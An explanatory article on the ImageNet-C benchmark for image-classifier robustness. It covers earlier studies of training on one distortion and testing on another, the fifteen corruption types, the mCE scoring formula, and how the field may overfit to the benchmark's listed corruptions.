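# The ImageNet-C corruption benchmark and overfitting to its corruption types

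## Image classifiers, corrupted images and overfitting to a benchmark

ImageNet-C is a collection of damaged photographs for testing image classifiers, the programs that name the object in a picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied fifteen types of synthetic damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ordinary test photographs. ImageNet-C became the standard measure of how well a classifier copes with poor images, and new training methods soon cut the error rates on it sharply. Researchers have since argued about whether those methods made classifiers better with damaged images in general or mostly with these fifteen types of damage.

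### Classifiers and ImageNet

An image classifier is a function *f* that takes an image *x*, a grid of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network assigns a probability to every label on the list, and the label with the highest probability is its top prediction. During training, a program feeds the network batches of labeled images and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to raise the probabilities of the correct labels.

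First-guess error, which papers usually call top-1 error, is the share of test images on which that guess is wrong. For a test set *S* of |*S*| images, each with a correct label *y*, it is

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. On undamaged test images this number is the clean error. Many papers also give a top-5 error, which forgives the classifier if the correct label is anywhere among its five most probable ones.

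The photographs and labels come from ImageNet, a database introduced in 2009 with over 3 million labelled images. By August 2014 it held about 14.2 million. Most work uses a much smaller part of it, which was used in an annual recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected the images for this part. They entered the name of each object into several image search engines, in several languages, and then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each picture showed the object. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

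Since 2012 this subset has had a fixed list of 1,000 classes, 120 of them breeds of dog. It holds 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers never released the labels of the test images, so, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out, researchers normally evaluate their models on the validation images. In papers on ImageNet, "validation set" and "test set" therefore tend to mean the same 50,000 images, which are also the ones Hendrycks and Dietterich corrupted.

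AlexNet is the older of two networks that recur as points of reference. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented it in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It is a convolutional network, meaning that its early layers slide small filters across the image and respond to the same local pattern wherever it appears. It has eight layers and 60 million parameters. A variant of it won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, and this result led most of the computer vision field to adopt neural networks.

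ResNet-50 came from an attempt to train deeper networks. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported that extra layers could make a network worse, even on the images it was trained on. A plain 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.5%, against 27.9% for an 18-layer one. To fix this, they added shortcut connections. If a block of layers computes *F*(*x*), the network passes on *F*(*x*) + *x*, so a block that isn't useful can output something near zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. ResNet-50 is the 50-layer version, and it became the usual network for testing new training methods. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured a clean error of 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50.

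### Shifts, corruptions and augmentations

A model's clean error predicts its future performance well only if future images resemble the test images. Statisticians call the unknown process that produces images and labels with certain frequencies a distribution. A distribution shift occurs when the images a model is used on come from a different distribution than its training images. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) list everyday causes, namely different lighting, a worse camera, a photo filter and heavy file compression.

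Corruptions are one family of such shifts. A corruption is a change that lowers an image's quality without changing which object it shows, and that is not tailored to the classifier under test. Adding fog to a photograph of a bus is a corruption. Replacing the photograph with a drawing of a bus, or photographing buses in a country where they look different, are other kinds of shift.

Data augmentation is the standard defence. The people training the model add altered copies of the training images, with the labels unchanged, so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. AlexNet already depended on it. Krizhevsky and colleagues shrank each image to 256 by 256 pixels, then trained on random 224-by-224 patches and their mirror images. This multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar. They also shifted the colours of each image at random, reasoning that an object's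 identity doesn't change with the colour of the light. The colour shifts alone reduced the top-1 error by more than a percentage point.

Augmentations and corruptions are both functions that alter an image without changing its correct label. Researchers apply augmentations during training and corruptions during testing. Anyone who knows the test corruptions could therefore use them as augmentations and get a very good score. Mintun and colleagues call this adapting "trivially", and for this reason they treat the corruptions in a robustness test as ones the model should not have seen in training.

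### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote down what they wanted to measure. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y* for an image and label drawn from a distribution 𝒟. Corruption robustness puts a corruption *c* in between and averages over a set *C* of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big].$$

For each corruption, the measure takes the share of images the classifier still gets right when that corruption is applied to all of them. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to corruptions that occur more often.

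They contrast this with adversarial robustness, which a great deal of research had come to treat as the meaning of "robustness" altogether. A common formula for it is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

δ is a small pattern added to the pixels, and the budget *b* limits its size. Under one common measure of size, every pixel value must change by less than *b*. The minimum means that the classifier's score is its accuracy under the most harmful δ within the budget. As written, the formula adds the same δ to every image. In practice, attacks usually compute a new δ for each image, which lowers the classifier's accuracy further.

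Average-case robustness is a classifier's accuracy across the corruptions it typically meets, while worst-case robustness is its accuracy against an opponent who has studied it. Suppose a classifier labels 70% of foggy images correctly, 60% of noisy ones and 50% of blurred ones. If the three are equally common, its corruption robustness is 60%. An opponent who knows the network's parameters could instead compute a change too faint for a person to notice and push the accuracy far below 50%.

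Neither number can replace the other. Fog changes pixels by much more than a typical budget *b* allows, so a guarantee within the budget doesn't cover fog. Good results on fog, in turn, do not rule out a damaging δ. The average can also hide a failure on one corruption, which would matter to someone driving in that weather. A classifier that scores 90%, 90% and 0% on the three corruptions also averages 60%.

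The larger difficulty with the first formula is the set *C*, which is supposed to reflect real-world corruptions and their frequencies. Nobody has that list, so a benchmark has to substitute a short one. The score is an average over the short list, and it measures general robustness only to the extent that the listed corruptions represent those left out.

### Two kinds of overfitting

Overfitting usually means that a model fits its training images too closely. It learns accidental features of those images along with the ones that distinguish a toucan from a pelican, and then does worse on new images. AlexNet shows why this is a standing danger. Picking one label out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, so 1.2 million labelled images supply roughly 12 million bits to determine 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported substantial overfitting when they left out the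 random patches. A simple test for overfitting is to compare a model's error on its training images with its error on images kept out of training.

A research field can overfit too, even if each model in it is sound. Thousands of people test their ideas on the same benchmark, keep those that score well and drop the rest. Over the years, their methods may come to suit the benchmark better than they suit the real world. Torralba and Efros (2011) were already complaining in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that some datasets had become "closed worlds unto themselves".

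What exactly the field has fitted makes a great difference, and the obvious suspect, the test images themselves, turns out to be mostly innocent. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new images by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They split the difference between a model's error on the old test set *S* and on the new one *S′* into three parts:

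$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'}).$$

The first part is the effect of tuning models on the old test images. The second is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new image sources. The third is chance, which with 10,000 images amounts to about one percentage point either way.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which Recht and colleagues attributed to the new images being a little harder rather than to tuning. If tuning were the cause, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less. AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and the best model from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred contests on the website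 Kaggle, and also found little sign that entrants had overfitted to the data behind the public ranking.

These results are reassuring only about the reuse of images, because a new test can reveal overfitting only to the features it changes. Recht and colleagues copied the original procedure, so their test would have missed any overfitting to the procedure itself. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, changed the procedure. They kept the validation images but had people relabel them by a more careful method, and found that the gains of recent models were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old ones.

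For ImageNet-C, the relevant feature is the list of corruption types. In a hypothetical example, a benchmark lists five corruptions, and a research group proposes training on photographs with random dots and a little smoothing added. Someone later tests the same network on five corruptions not on the list. The numbers are first-guess error rates in per cent.

| Listed corruption | Before | After | Unlisted corruption | Before | After |
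|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 64 | 40 | Lens glare | 63 | 63 |
| Film grain | 58 | 38 | Raindrops | 61 | 61 |
| Dead pixels | 62 | 41 | Colour cast | 52 | 52 |
| Poor focus | 57 | 39 | Creased print | 60 | 60 |
| Camera shake | 59 | 42 | Stripes | 64 | 64 |
| **Average** | **60** | **40** | **Average** | **60** | **60** |

The group can truthfully report that it has removed a third of the errors on the benchmark. The network has not memorised any pictures either, and the gain will also appear on new photographs with the five listed corruptions. Only the right-hand columns show that the method helps with specks and smears and nothing else. If a share *q* of the damaged images in some real use have the listed corruptions, the method gains 20*q* points there, which may be anything from zero to 20.

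No one in this example needs to have cheated. The group trained on something that resembles the benchmark's sensor noise, but never on that exact noise. Even if the group had chosen its method without considering the benchmark, selection might have led the field to the same result, since out of a hundred proposals, those that happen to suit the five listed corruptions get attention. Hendrycks and Dietterich recognized a more direct form of this problem from the start. They warned in an appendix that fitting the corruption types of ImageNet-C would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness.

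Mintun and colleagues treat robustness as a second learning task on top of classification, with the augmentations as the training set and the corruptions as the test set. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has fifteen corruption types and several augmentation schemes combine only about ten basic operations. Researchers with a million images can perhaps be careless about separating the data for choosing a method from the data for judging it, but not with only fifteen examples. Mintun and colleagues therefore ask for a separate test set of corruption types. A held-out corruption, in this sense, is a type that nobody used in training or in choosing the method or its settings.

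Real methods seldom behave as neatly as the invented one. More often, part of the gain carries over to held-out corruptions, and the useful figure is how much. The two averages in the table are comparable because the original network, which was not trained on either group of corruptions, has a 60% error on both. If the unlisted corruptions had simply been harder, a higher error on them would have shown very little. Whether training on particular corruptions counts as overfitting also depends on what is claimed for the method. Training against sensor noise and poor focus is good engineering for a camera that only ever suffers from those two, but it becomes overfitting when someone presents the score as evidence about glare and rain.

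## Before 2019: training on one distortion did not protect against another

Between 2016 and 2018, a few research groups tested whether a classifier trained to handle one kind of poor image also handles other kinds better. They mostly used the term "distortions", which includes the corruptions defined above and some other changes, such as turning a photograph on its side. Most of the results were discouraging, but the exceptions suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which two distortions are compared.

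### Blur and noise do the most harm

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four existing networks, including a version of AlexNet, on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They applied five distortions to the images at increasing strengths: blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of file compression. Reduced contrast did little harm to the networks' accuracy, and neither did compression until it was extreme.

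Blur and noise reduced the networks' accuracy more. To add the noise, which was Gaussian, a program adds a random number from a bell curve to every colour value of every pixel, and the curve's standard deviation sets the strength. At a standard deviation of 90, with colour values from 0 to 255, the networks' average accuracy was below 20%. Dodge and Karam thought that people could still recognise these images easily.

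They called training on low-quality images the "obvious solution" but left it to future work. They also worried that it might reduce accuracy on high-quality ones.

### From one blur to another

Later in 2016, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich tried this remedy for blur in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*. They took VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it by briefly continuing its training on a new mix of images. Three epochs, or passes through the training set, were enough.

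Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The pattern of weights, called the kernel, determines the type of blur. A disk-shaped kernel imitates an out-of-focus lens, a straight line imitates steady motion, and a wandering curve imitates camera shake. Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the network on different blurs and tested each copy on all the blurs. The table gives some of their top-5 accuracies in per cent.

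| Test images | Original network | Tuned on sharp and strongly defocused images | Tuned on sharp and camera-shake images | Tuned on strongly defocused images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 16.1 |
| Moderate defocus | 81.5 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 67.0 |
| Strong defocus | 61.0 | 87.9 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 79.6 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.6 | 88.5 | 28.0 |

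Tuning on one kind of blur often helped with another. Tuning on camera shake raised accuracy on strong defocus by 21 points, about four fifths of the gain from tuning on strong defocus itself. Tuning on strong defocus gave about half of the possible gain on camera shake. But tuning on defocus made the network slightly worse on horizontal motion. Vasiljevic and colleagues attributed this to the geometry of the two blurs, since defocus removes fine detail in every direction and horizontal motion removes it in only one. The camera-shake kernels came in many shapes, which may be why training on them helped with everything else.

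When they left sharp images out of the training mix (last column), the network became very good at recognising images with one type of blur but lost most of its ability to recognise sharp photographs. For this reason, Dodge and Karam kept half of every training batch undistorted in their later experiments.

Vasiljevic and colleagues reported "a fair amount of generalization" between blurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C paper interpreted their work as showing that fine-tuning on one type of blur is not enough to generalise to others. That is true of defocus and motion blur, but it leaves out the camera-shake result.

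### From noise to blur and back

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, tested noise and blur, a harder pair because noise adds false fine detail to an image and blur removes real detail. They fine-tuned copies of VGG-16 on clean images only, on clean and noisy images, on clean and blurred images, and on all three. For each copy, they plotted accuracy against the strength of the distortion and measured the area under the curve, scaled so that 1.00 means the network classified every image correctly at every strength. These are the areas for 50 ImageNet classes.

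| Fine-tuned on | Tested on noise | Tested on blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Clean and noisy images | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Clean and blurred images | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Clean, noisy and blurred images | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Training on noise raised the score on noise by 0.25 and the score on blur by 0.02. Training on blur slightly lowered the score on noise. The results were similar on three other image collections, where training raised the score on the distortion it used by about 0.20 or more and changed the score on the other distortion by between −0.01 and +0.05.

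The bottom row helps to explain the failure. One network of the same size could handle noise and blur nearly as well as the two specialists, so the noise-trained network had enough capacity but no blurred images to learn from.

Dodge and Karam proposed keeping the specialists and adding a small "gating" network that weights each specialist's answer according to the image. This scored 0.78 on noise and 0.68 on blur, slightly better than the specialists. But someone still has to know the distortions in advance and train a specialist for each, and the system had none for rain, for example.

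### People as a yardstick

A network that fails on a blurred photograph may have a defect, or the photograph may contain too little information to classify. Researchers tested people on the same task to distinguish between these explanations.

In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), Dodge and Karam asked 15 people on Mechanical Turk to tell ten breeds of dog apart. Participants could look for as long as they liked, with example photographs on the screen. They saw each test image at its strongest distortion first, then in a milder version if they got it wrong. People did far better than three networks on both noise and blur, even when the network had been fine-tuned on that distortion. The gap was smaller in a later laboratory experiment, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), in which eight subjects saw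 each image for only 100 milliseconds and sorted them into easy classes such as flamingos and elephants. The fine-tuned networks came close to human accuracy except at the strongest distortions.

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, compared people with pretrained networks without further training. A moderate amount of noise lowered human accuracy from 80.5% to 75.1%, VGG-16's from 89.9% to 44.0%, and AlexNet's from 70.0% to 19.3%. Dodge and Karam objected that such a comparison is unfair to the networks, because people may have seen distorted images before and these networks had not.

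Geirhos and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Besides noise, they tested "eidolons", computer-generated distortions that hardly anyone sees outside a vision laboratory. At one intermediate strength, people still named 75.3% of the objects, while the networks averaged 38.3%. Prior practice with eidolons can't explain that gap. But a lifetime of rain, reflections and dirty windows may prepare people for distortions in general, in which case their advantage would still come from training, but of a much more varied kind.

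### Networks trained on every distortion but one

In the most thorough of these studies, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested people on a wide range of distortions and then trained networks on most of the same ones.

They used twelve image manipulations. Two changed the colours, one by removing them and the other by swapping each for its opposite. Five others lowered the contrast, rotated the image, added noise, kept only the coarse detail, or kept only the fine detail. Two more altered the image's frequency components, which are the patterns of coarse and fine stripes that combine to form it. The last three were eidolons.

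In each trial, the observer saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise for another 200, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, such as dog, chair or airplane. The noise was meant to cut short further processing in the brain, since a network passes each image through its layers only once. Most of the experiments had five or six observers, and there were 82,880 trials in total. Random guessing among the 16 classes would be correct 6.25% of the time.

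Three ready-made networks matched the observers on the two colour changes but did worse on the other ten manipulations. When the noise was strong, one of them, a 152-layer ResNet, labelled almost every image a bottle.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50s with 16 outputs from scratch. They trained each network in the first group on a single kind of image. These networks beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion they were trained on, which Dodge and Karam's fine-tuned networks had not done. The amount of data is a likely reason, since Dodge and Karam had 25 training photographs per class and Geirhos and colleagues had about a fifth of ImageNet.

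On other distortions, networks trained on one distortion were sometimes slightly better than a network trained on ordinary photographs and sometimes worse. The most striking failure involved uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which look much alike to a person. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. A network trained on either kind of noise was close to chance on the other.

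The way the images were made suggests an explanation, though the paper doesn't offer it. Before adding either noise, the program turned the photograph grey and cut its contrast to 30%, by the formula

$$x' = 0.3\,x + 0.35,$$

where *x* is a pixel's original brightness between 0 and 1. All the new values lie between 0.35 and 0.65. In a salt-and-pepper image, then, every pure black or white pixel is certain to be noise and every other pixel is certain to be intact. A network can learn to discard the first kind and read the second. This is an excellent trick for salt-and-pepper noise, but it is useless for uniform noise, which leaves hardly any pixel intact.

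Training on several distortions at once did not protect against a new one either, in an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They trained two networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight kinds they were trained on, but only around 11 to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the images contained enough information to classify them.

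Differences in training length complicate some of the comparisons. The single-distortion networks trained for 100 epochs, while those that saw several distortions trained for 200. Networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion did better than the single-distortion networks, even on a few distortions that neither had seen. Geirhos and colleagues warned that this improvement might be largely due to the longer training, because a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved when it trained for 200 epochs. The result for the left-out noise doesn't have this problem, since the two networks had the longer training and still failed.

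That result has other limits. Geirhos and colleagues left out only the two noises in this way, and both were among the hardest distortions for every network that had not trained on them. They did not test, for example, how a network trained on everything except blur would do on blur. The scores come from one intermediate strength of each distortion, and there are no human measurements for salt-and-pepper noise, only an informal impression that people would do about as well as on uniform noise. Rusak, Schott and colleagues pointed out in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) that the noise was also very strong, and they got better results by training with milder noise.

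### The lessons for benchmark design

This work led researchers to the rule that a fair test of robustness uses only corruptions absent from training. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that training on every distortion is impossible because there are endlessly many. Hendrycks and Dietterich cited these studies when they adopted the rule for ImageNet-C.

The evidence for the rule was stronger than for the blunter claim that training on one distortion never helps with another, since training on camera shake had helped with defocus. But the experiments gave no way to predict when training on one distortion would help with another. Human judgement about which distortions were related was a poor guide, as the results for the two noises showed.

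The second conclusion was that broad robustness is possible, because people have it. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave the example of new Instagram filters, which cause people no trouble. This shows that a visual system can handle unfamiliar distortions, but not that a network could learn to do so from 1.2 million mostly clean photographs. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared people and networks again in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). The best networks matched or beat people on most of 17 sets of altered images, and the largest improvement came from training on far more images.

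## How ImageNet-C was built and scored in 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C so that research groups would stop choosing their own distortions, such as particular noises and blurs. That practice meant nobody could compare results between papers, and a group could easily report only the distortions that its method handled well. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a fixed public dataset would prevent such cherry-picking and "moving goal posts". They also wanted to show which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications, because they considered robustness to poor images essential for using neural networks there at all. Speech recognition was a precedent, as researchers had long tested those systems on standard collections of recordings with street noise and background chatter.

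The benchmark first appeared in a preprint by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. The preprint paired ImageNet-C with Icons-50, a set of icons for testing whether classifiers recognise objects in unfamiliar styles. The 2019 paper replaced Icons-50 with ImageNet-P, which measures how often a classifier's prediction changes between nearly identical images. The fifteen corruption types and the scoring formulas stayed the same.

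### Fifteen types in four groups

ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at 224 by 224 pixels. A program produces 75 corrupted copies of each image, one for each of fifteen corruption types at each of five severities, for a total of 3.75 million test images.

The causes in the table come from Hendrycks and Dietterich. The settings come from YAMLE, a machine-learning software package that includes an adapted copy of their code.

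| Group | Corruption type | Real cause | Settings at severities 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | Standard deviation 8% and 38% of the brightness range |
| | Shot noise | Light arrives in separate particles | 60 and 3 particles on average at full brightness |
| | Impulse noise | Bit errors | 3% and 27% of colour values replaced by extremes |
| Blur | Defocus blur | Lens out of focus | Disk with a radius of 3 and 10 pixels |
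| | Frosted glass blur | Frosted windows or panels | Pixels swapped up to 1 and 4 pixels away |
| | Motion blur | Fast-moving camera | Spread of 3 and 15 pixels along a line |
| | Zoom blur | Camera rushing towards the object | Copies up to 10% and 30% larger, averaged |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | Image whitened by 20% and 45%, plus flakes |
| | Frost | Ice crystals on the lens | Picture of frost added at 40% and 75% strength |
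| | Fog | Fog | Contrast cut to 40% and 25%, plus a fog pattern |
| | Brightness | Changing daylight | 10% and 50% of the brightness range added |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting, colour of the object | Contrast cut to 40% and 5% |
| | Elastic transformation | None given | Broad warps at 1 and 2, fine ripples from 3 to 5 |
| | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution image | Shrunk to 60% and 25% of its width, then enlarged |
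| | JPEG compression | Lossy file format | Quality setting of 25 and 7 |

Most of these programs are only a few lines long. For shot noise, the program treats each colour value as an expected number of light particles and draws a random count with that average. At severity 5, a fully bright value stands for three particles, so the count can easily be one or two, and the picture becomes very grainy. For frosted glass, the program blurs the image slightly, swaps pixels with randomly chosen neighbours and blurs it again. The fog program is more complex. It uses the diamond-square algorithm, which fills a grid by repeatedly averaging nearby points and adding a random amount that shrinks at each step. The program then adds this cloudy pattern to the photograph and rescales the sum to the original brightness range.

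Real fog varies even at a fixed density, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation to the corruptions wherever they could. Each photograph therefore has its own fog cloud. Frost varies less because the program cuts a random patch from one of a few stored pictures of frost. In YAMLE's copy of the code, it picks from only the first five of six pictures, apparently by oversight, so a network could do well on frost by learning to ignore those five.

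Some corruption types also cover less than their names suggest. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that brightness varies with daylight and that contrast can be high or low, but their code only brightens images and only lowers their contrast. A network could do very well on both types and still fail on underexposed photographs.

The severity scale has no common unit across corruption types. At severity 5, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 97 on the scale from 0 to 255, slightly more than the 90 at which the networks in Dodge and Karam's first study fell below 20% accuracy. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering what image-recognition networks represent, leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object. A corruption is supposed to leave the object recognisable, so such images arguably don't belong in ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported no human scores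 on ImageNet-C, so their paper doesn't show how low an error is achievable at severity 5.

Hendrycks and Dietterich expected that better results on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains", because the corruptions are diverse and numerous, but they reported no experiment that tests this. The count of 75 also overstates the diversity, since it includes each type of corruption at five strengths. Mu and Gilmer (2019) selected corruptions more systematically for MNIST-C, a similar benchmark built from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They started with 31 candidates, trained networks on various combinations of them, and kept 15, avoiding groups of corruptions on which networks performed alike. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not describe a selection process like this.

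### The rules for training and tuning

Researchers may train their network on the ImageNet training images and any other dataset. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the fifteen corruption types and asked anyone who did so to state it clearly. In their stricter 2018 preprint, they had written that the network "should not be trained on any of the 75 corruptions".

Mu and Gilmer showed how much such training can distort a score. They fine-tuned a small convolutional network on all 31 of their corruptions, which raised its average accuracy on them from 90.4% to 98.0%. They then repeated the fine-tuning 31 times, each time leaving out a different corruption and testing on it. The average accuracy on the omitted corruptions was 91.7%, only 1.3 points higher than without fine-tuning. Someone who saw only the 98.0% would therefore overestimate how well the network handles corruptions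 it was not trained on.

The 2019 rules explicitly allow standard augmentation, such as cropping and mirroring, and training on distortions outside the benchmark's list. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave uniform noise as an example of such a distortion, though it is fairly similar to the benchmark's Gaussian noise. They set no limit on how similar a training distortion may be to a test corruption, so a research group can train on something very close to part of the test without breaking the rules.

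Researchers who chose a method's settings, such as the strength of the training noise, by their ImageNet-C scores would also fit the method to the fifteen types. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore supplied four optional extra types for tuning, one for each group.

- **Speckle noise** adds a random amount that tends to be larger for brighter pixels.
- **Gaussian blur** uses a kernel that gives nearer pixels more weight.
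- **Spatter** covers parts of the image with drops, as if there were rain or mud on the lens. In the code, severities 1 to 3 are water and 4 and 5 are mud.
- **Saturate** makes colours paler at severities 1 and 2 and more vivid from 3 to 5.

Code for all nineteen corruption types is easy to get. *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a small Python package on PyPI, runs any of them with the same command and marks the last four as validation functions. Training on the test corruptions therefore takes no more effort than tuning on the four validation types, and the rules depend on researchers' honesty. Some researchers later blurred the distinction by testing on all nineteen types.

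The extra types offer limited protection against overfitting even when researchers use them as intended, because some closely resemble corruptions in the test. Speckle noise is similar to shot noise, but it grows in proportion to a pixel's brightness rather than to its square root. Gaussian blur differs from defocus blur mainly in the shape of the kernel. Settings that work well on the extra types will probably work well on shot noise and defocus blur too, but could still do badly on corruptions unlike those in either list.

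### Smaller versions

Testing a network on 3.75 million images takes time, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also released smaller versions. CIFAR-10-C uses the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes. The files in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019) hold the whole test set at each severity in turn, from 1 to 5. Tiny ImageNet-C has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. ImageNet-C itself also comes in a 64-by-64 version and in a version sized for the Inception family of networks.

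The corruptions in these versions are milder because a small image has less detail to lose. In YAMLE's code, the standard deviation of Gaussian noise at severity 5 is 38% of the brightness range for full-size images, 18% for 64-pixel images and 10% for 32-pixel images. The strongest JPEG setting is quality 7 for full-size images and quality 40 for 32-pixel images.

In 2018 Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that results on 32-by-32 images do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. They left this warning out of the 2019 paper, where they offered CIFAR-10-C for further experiments. They published no figures to support the warning, so its strength is hard to judge. Still, a method tested only on CIFAR-10-C needs a separate test on full-size images.

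### Corruption error and mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to summarise 75 error rates in one number. The corruption types differ in difficulty; for example, fog hides an object more often than extra brightness does. To adjust for this, they divided a classifier's errors on each type by AlexNet's errors on the same type.

Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the first-guess error of classifier *f* on images with corruption type *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error (CE) is

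$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f}=\frac{E_{1,c}^{f}+E_{2,c}^{f}+E_{3,c}^{f}+E_{4,c}^{f}+E_{5,c}^{f}}{E_{1,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}+E_{2,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}+E_{3,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}+E_{4,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}+E_{5,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}=\frac{\bar E_c^{f}}{\bar E_c^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

where $\bar E_c$ is the average over the five severities. The mean corruption error is the average of the fifteen results:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^{f}.$$

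Papers give both as percentages. The formula adds up the errors before dividing, so a percentage point of error counts equally at every severity of a given corruption type. Dividing at each severity first and then averaging the five ratios would give more weight to the mild severities, where AlexNet makes fewer errors.

The next table lists AlexNet's average errors and ResNet-50's results. The relative CE is explained below. The last column shows how much the mCE falls when a classifier's average error on that corruption type falls by one percentage point.

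| Corruption type | AlexNet's error (%) | ResNet-50's CE (%) | ResNet-50's relative CE (%) | Fall in mCE per point of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 | 0.075 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 | 0.075 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 | 0.072 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 | 0.081 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 | 0.081 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 | 0.085 |
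| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 | 0.084 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 | 0.077 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 | 0.081 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 | 0.081 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 | 0.118 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 | 0.078 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 | 146 | 0.103 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 | 0.093 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 132 | 0.110 |

AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and ResNet-50's is 76.7%. mCE measures error relative to AlexNet's, so 76.7% is not the share of images ResNet-50 gets wrong. Multiplying each of its corruption errors by AlexNet's error on the same corruption shows that share to be about 61%, compared with 79% for AlexNet. A classifier that got every image wrong would have an mCE of about 129%. If the corruptions didn't raise ResNet-50's error above the clean 23.9%, its mCE would still be about 31%.

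The division has a side effect. Suppose a new method corrects 500 of the 50,000 images at every severity of one corruption type, which is one percentage point of error. The mCE then falls by

$$\frac{1}{15}\times\frac{1}{\bar E_c^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

percentage points. For brightness this is 1/(15 × 0.565) = 0.118, and for impulse noise it is 1/(15 × 0.923) = 0.072. Correcting an image with added brightness is therefore worth 63% more than correcting one with impulse noise, only because AlexNet was better at the former. None of these weights reflects how often a corruption occurs in the real world, although the definition of corruption robustness that Hendrycks and Dietterich started from depends on exactly that.

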